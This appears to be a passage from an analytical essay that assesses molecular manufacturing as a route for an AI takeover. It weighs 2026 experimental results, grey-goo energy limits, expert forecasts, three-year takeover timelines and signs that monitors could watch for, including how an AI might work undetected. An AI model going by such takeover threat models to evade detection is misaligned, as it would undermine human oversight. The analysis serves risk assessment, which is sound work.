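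The formula also assumes that the failure of one route doesn't change the odds of the others. If one failure instead lowered the chance for each of the remaining nine from 30% to 20%, the total would fall from 97% to 87%. The size of the drop depends on why the route failed. If molecular manufacturing failed because diamond surfaces are hard to image, cyberattacks would be no less likely to work. If it failed because even a superintelligence needs years of experiments to make anything new, engineered disease and better robots would look less likely too. A failure might also suggest that Yudkowsky judges technologies badly, which would weaken his other technical claims but not arguments that other people have made independently.

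The chess comparison is weaker than it seems, because people trust a chess master based on a long record of wins, and no superintelligence has a record of taking over anything. Without one, concrete examples provide more of the evidence, so the failure of one example should count for more. However, titotal's post argued that molecular manufacturing was far off and might never work, without showing that it was impossible. This justifies a smaller change than Bob's explanation did.

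### Applying the same test to the 2026 results

If failure to place carbon on diamond was evidence against molecular manufacturing, success on silicon has to be evidence for it. The size of the change depends on how surprising the success would have been if self-copying machines were impossible. Suppose someone gave molecular manufacturing a 50% chance of being possible. They thought there was a 40% chance of seeing reliable carbon transfers by 2026 if it was possible, and a 25% chance if it wasn't, because single reactions can work even if no machine can ever be built from them. After the results, their estimate should be

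(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 62%.

That is a substantial rise, but only in the chance that the technology is possible. If the chance of having it within ten years rose in the same proportion, from 2% to 2.5%, the added risk in the sceptical case would go from 0.02% to 0.025%. A reader who thought Bob's news should not measurably change the forecast for the ship should think the same about the carbon transfers and the risk of AI catastrophe.

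The complaint about Alice also applies to supporters of molecular manufacturing. They spent years predicting that probes would build diamond, but the success came on silicon with a different tool. That result still counts in their favour, but less than success with the original plan would have.

The experiments may also lead to technologies other than molecular manufacturing. Cowie and colleagues introduce their work as a step towards molecular electronics, artificial lattices and quantum devices. None of these needs moving parts or machines that copy themselves, so the field could thrive for decades without getting much closer to a nanofactory. Blue and colleagues mention manufactured products with every atom in place, but only as an eventual goal.

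### Whether loose replicators could overrun the world

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial replicators might outcompete living things. For example, plants with leaves like solar cells could crowd out real plants. The idea that tiny machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves became known as "grey goo".

By the time of Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), Drexler thought grey goo could happen only if someone designed it deliberately. He and Phoenix still considered it physically possible, and Phoenix thought someone would probably try to make it eventually. But as in 2004, both worried more about other dangers from molecular manufacturing. Factories with machinery fixed in place would make such replicators unnecessary for industry, though an AI that wanted to kill people might still have reasons to design them.

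In 2000, Freitas calculated how fast replicators could consume the living world. He assumed they would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram converted. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, which he thought was near the limit for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months. Faster replicators would warm the planet more and be easier to notice.

A rough check gives a similar answer. The living world has a dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it all would release 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is 3.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the heating from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide.

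Freitas also pointed out that machines that ate living things to make diamond might run out of energy before they had used all the carbon. Diamond stores about five times as much energy as the same volume of vegetable protein, and 10 to 12 times as much as wood. He thought machines made from the elements in air and powered by sunlight would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

These limits apply to a much bigger project than the one in *AGI Ruin*, where the machines only have to reach people. At an arbitrary one milligram per person, eight billion people would require eight tonnes of machines. Making them would release about as much heat as the electrical energy a large power station produces in 13 minutes. Starting from one gram, the machines would reach eight tonnes after 23 doublings but would need another 37 to match the mass of the living world. Heat would reveal them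 only near the end, so finding them earlier would require some other kind of monitoring.

In a 2023 essay, a blogger who writes about chemistry and biology argued that machines of this kind could not do better than bacteria at all. The essay makes more than a dozen objections, including these:

- Algae and bacteria often stop growing because they run short of iron, so machines made mostly of iron would do far worse.
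- Without water inside, small parts would stick together.
- A vacuum inside would leak whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out again would use too much energy.
- Parts that handle molecules have to change shape, as enzymes do, and anything that flexible shakes too much to place atoms accurately.
- A machine could not remove carbon from a diamond shell at low temperature, so it could not open the shell to reproduce.

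One reader objected that researchers had simulated diamond-building tools that do not resemble enzymes, and asked what was wrong with those. The blogger answered that such tools need a high vacuum and that nothing like an enzyme could make the reactive chemicals they use. Another reader thought the essay changed one feature of a cell at a time and kept the rest, when a machine could, for example, receive electrical or mechanical power through its wall instead of taking in fuel molecules.

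The published designs avoid at least one of the problems. The Merkle–Freitas assembler, for example, would not have to take its hull apart to copy itself, but it would need a prepared liquid and ready-made molecules. None of the designs described earlier could operate outdoors, where the essay's points about leaks, water and scarce materials are strongest.

An artificial replicator also wouldn't have to outperform bacteria to be dangerous. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes in a rich broth, but a much slower replicator could still do enormous harm if nothing ate it or made it ill. One reader suggested using biology to multiply and dry machinery to make the products that biology cannot. The blogger thinks grey goo isn't worth worrying about, but doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have no other way to take over.

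### How assessors have weighed the risk

The assessments below estimate when molecular manufacturing might arrive or rank it against other dangers, but none gives a probability of catastrophe by this route.

Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. Its review relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler, Phoenix and Moriarty. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Open Philanthropy was more concerned about weapons, such as new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium, than about grey goo. It concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. The reviewer had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford.

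The most detailed estimates come from *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) by Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 20% to 70%. The definition covers any nanoscale machinery that could make a wide range of excellent products cheaply and quickly, not just diamond-building machines. If the technology is possible, Snodin's median guess for its arrival was 2110.

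Snodin also guessed that there was a 4–5% chance of its arriving by 2040. Of this, 1–2% was for arrival without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The rest came from multiplying three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (developed between then and 2040) ≈ 3%.

Snodin called these figures made up and unstable, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Someone who now gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 would get 14% from the same formula. The 40% should probably rise as well, because earlier AI would leave more time before 2040. These figures are the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that anyone uses it to cause a catastrophe.

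*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, rates the problem "Sometimes recommended", below the group's top priorities. It takes its main estimates from Snodin, so its rating adds little independent evidence.

Forethought lists molecular manufacturing among four examples of destructive technologies that rapid AI progress could bring, along with engineered diseases, swarms of drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. It adds that molecular manufacturing could be used to make the other three, so the risks overlap. In the 2026 Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases of industrial growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and molecular manufacturing comes last. If that order is right, an AI could become self-sufficient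 before it had a nanofactory.

### If a takeover came within three years

An AI takeover could come much sooner than the ten years assumed in the table, and it would not have to involve nanotechnology. *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes ways that people could lose control of AI and does not mention nanotechnology.

Three years would be a very short time to complete the missing stages, from reloading a tool to building a machine that makes its own tools. If a superintelligence existed on the first day, and each experiment took a month and depended on the one before, it could run 36 in a row, or about seven for each of the five stages in the earlier estimate. If it appeared after two years, it could run 12, or about two per stage.

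Anyone who expects a takeover that soon should therefore expect it to rely mainly on existing technology. If, in the less sceptical case, the chance of having molecular manufacturing falls from 60% within ten years to 5% within three, and the other inputs stay the same, the added risk falls from 13% to about 1%. A robot industry would also have less time to grow, and if it doubled every year, it would be only eight times larger after three years. That makes it a little more likely that no other route would suffice, unless the AI could keep people working for it.

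### Signs that should change the estimate

Some results would justify giving this route considerably more weight:

- Researchers reload a molecular tool and use it many times.
- A probe builds a stiff three-dimensional part, detaches it and fits it into a mechanism that works.
- Failures become rarer than one in 10,000 without an image after every step.
- Someone publishes calculations in advance that correctly predict how a new reaction will go, including how it fails.
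- A protein machine builds stiff parts from another material, and those parts work when dry.

Successful predictions may be the most important of these for a threat model about AI, because they would suggest that a superintelligence could skip most of the experiments.

Other results should lower the weight. Yields might keep falling as structures become more crowded, or each new fragment might take years to master. Other laboratories might fail to repeat the carbon transfers, or a well-funded project might spend years failing to reload a tool. Early evidence could come from the company in Ottawa, whose tools have so far only moved straight towards the build site and back. Blue and colleagues expect future work to use more complicated movements and to transfer fragments other than carbon pairs.

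Snodin expected many years of obvious development before advanced nanotechnology arrived, with companies and universities working on it openly, as they do on AI. Even a secret project would probably leave traces, such as relevant academics who suddenly stopped publishing. Snodin thought unexpectedly quick progress with probes was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to turn out much easier than it seemed. The 2026 results are a modest example of such progress.

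They also show how easily people can miss a warning sign. 80,000 Hours gives the formation of commercial research groups as one example. Snodin named the Canadian Bank Note project in 2022, yet a year later titotal still thought the field was nearly dead. Someone monitoring the field would have to follow patents, hiring and equipment purchases as well as papers.

People who follow the field could see how much work remains, but they might miss an AI doing that work in secret. The AI would still need unusual molecules, microscopes and vacuum equipment, or a great many custom proteins, so suppliers and contract laboratories might notice first. Open Philanthropy reported that its interviewees thought the technology's development would be very unlikely to surprise a close observer unless a government did it in secret, and they disagreed about how plausible that was.

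Monitoring would be cheap. Snodin suggested that two or three people should spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy, which includes more than monitoring. At half time, that is 1 to 1.5 full-time jobs, which would cost about $150,000 to $300,000 a year at $150,000 to $200,000 per job, compared with the $10 million to $100 million that Snodin guessed was going into well-directed research and development. An independent laboratory test of the carbon transfers would cost more. Snodin also warned that drawing attention to the technology, or publishing a detailed map of how to develop it, could speed it up, so the people doing this work might have to keep some findings private.
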